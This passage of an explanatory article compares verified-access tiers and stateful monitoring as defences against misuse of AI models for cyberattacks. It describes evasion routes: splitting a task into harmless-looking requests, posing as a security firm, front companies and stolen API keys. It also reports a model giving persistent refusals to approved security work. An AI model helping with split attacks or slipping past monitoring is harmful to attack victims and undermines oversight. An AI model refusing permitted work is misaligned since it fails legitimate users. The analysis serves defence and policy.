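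In April, Helton objected that Anthropic was hand-picking the organisations that could use Mythos while AI was making red teams much faster. The October changes partly addressed this complaint, but freelancers still can't apply for the top offensive tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI. In August, OpenAI seemed to offer both Daybreak tiers to individuals, but under its current guidance they can't apply for Red.

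Small firms can join Anthropic's Red Team tier without a recognised accreditation if they have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and can show recent work. A new firm or a skilled tester working alone would not qualify this way. Security companies also need separate approval for each service they offer to clients, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

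Approval doesn't guarantee consistent answers, either. OpenAI wrote that researchers had run into "persistent refusals" with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for approved security work. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, warned in September that legitimate work might still be blocked and limited the approval to the uses the applicant had described. Anthropic's October guidance repeats the warning for all three tiers.

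Some of these blocks are administrative. An Anthropic approval applies to one organisation's account, so an employee who signs in to another account gets the ordinary safeguards. On many business products, an administrator also has to turn on access. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit for the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is within the limit again. A user who gets a refusal may therefore have to rule out the wrong account, a setting and a forbidden task before concluding the classifier made a mistake.

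### Impostors and stolen accounts

Verification makes a false identity harder to use. The operators of the 2025 campaign could simply tell Claude that they worked for a security company. To get Red Team Access with the same story, they would need a registered business, evidence of its work and people willing to go through background checks. This would probably deter most criminals, but a state intelligence service could afford to set up a convincing company.

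Even a small error rate can matter, because an attacker who gets approved no longer has to split a task into ordinary-looking requests. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply and 50 are impostors. If the checks reject 96% of the impostors and 10% of the honest applicants, two impostors get in and 995 honest people are turned away. Only about one in 4,500 approved users is then an attacker. Stricter checks might stop the two impostors as well, but they would turn away more honest people.

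Identity checks also can't show what an approved person will do later, so both companies still monitor approved users, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access. Monitoring is harder when the approved work is penetration testing, which can leave much the same record as a crime. Anthropic also relies on in-house and government teams to confirm truthfully that each test is authorised.

Thieves can avoid the checks by taking over an account that has already passed them. A hardware key makes this much harder because a thief can't copy it or trick the owner into typing it into a fake website. But hardware keys don't protect API keys, and the hacktivist in Anthropic's September report used stolen API keys. Anthropic now requires organisations in its lowest tier to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key would soon stop working. It will stop accepting long-lived keys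 in that tier from 15 December 2026.

### What each response does about splitting

Stateful monitoring addresses splitting directly, since it can connect requests that look harmless on their own. Verified access mainly changes what honest professionals and successful impostors can get help with. A person who splits a job into ordinary coding requests may never need to apply for it, because the general model already answers those requests.

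| | Stateful monitoring | Verified access |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified user who splits a task | May connect the parts if they come from one account | Doesn't restrict the ordinary parts |
| Honest security professional | May help if the history supports an innocent explanation, but can also raise false alarms | Removes many blocks for those who qualify |
| Attacker who gets approved | May reveal work outside the agreed purpose | Gives the attacker help without any need to split |
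| Privacy cost | Keeps or analyses the requests of everyone it covers | Collects identity documents from applicants and usually keeps their requests |

Verified access can still make splitting harder indirectly. In Sun and colleagues' example, for every attacker who wants a part needed for an attack, ten honest users want the same part. If eight of those ten had verified access, the developer could block the part for everyone else and inconvenience only two honest users per attacker. This could work for exploit development, a specialised job whose practitioners can often prove what they do. It would work badly for debugging or repairing code, because nobody can expect every programmer to pass a security check before fixing a bug.

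The two responses also differ in whose privacy they affect. Verification requires a few people to give a lot of information in exchange for access they want. Monitoring covers many more users who have no interest in hacking and get nothing in return. Brown and colleagues' method would keep only 30 requests per user, but they would be the most suspicious-looking ones, which for an honest person may be the most sensitive or the easiest to misread.

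Verifying every user would provide the stable identities that monitoring requires and make throwaway accounts much harder to get. It would also tie a real name to every question people ask a model, including medical and legal ones. Attackers who didn't want to identify themselves could use an open-weight model instead.
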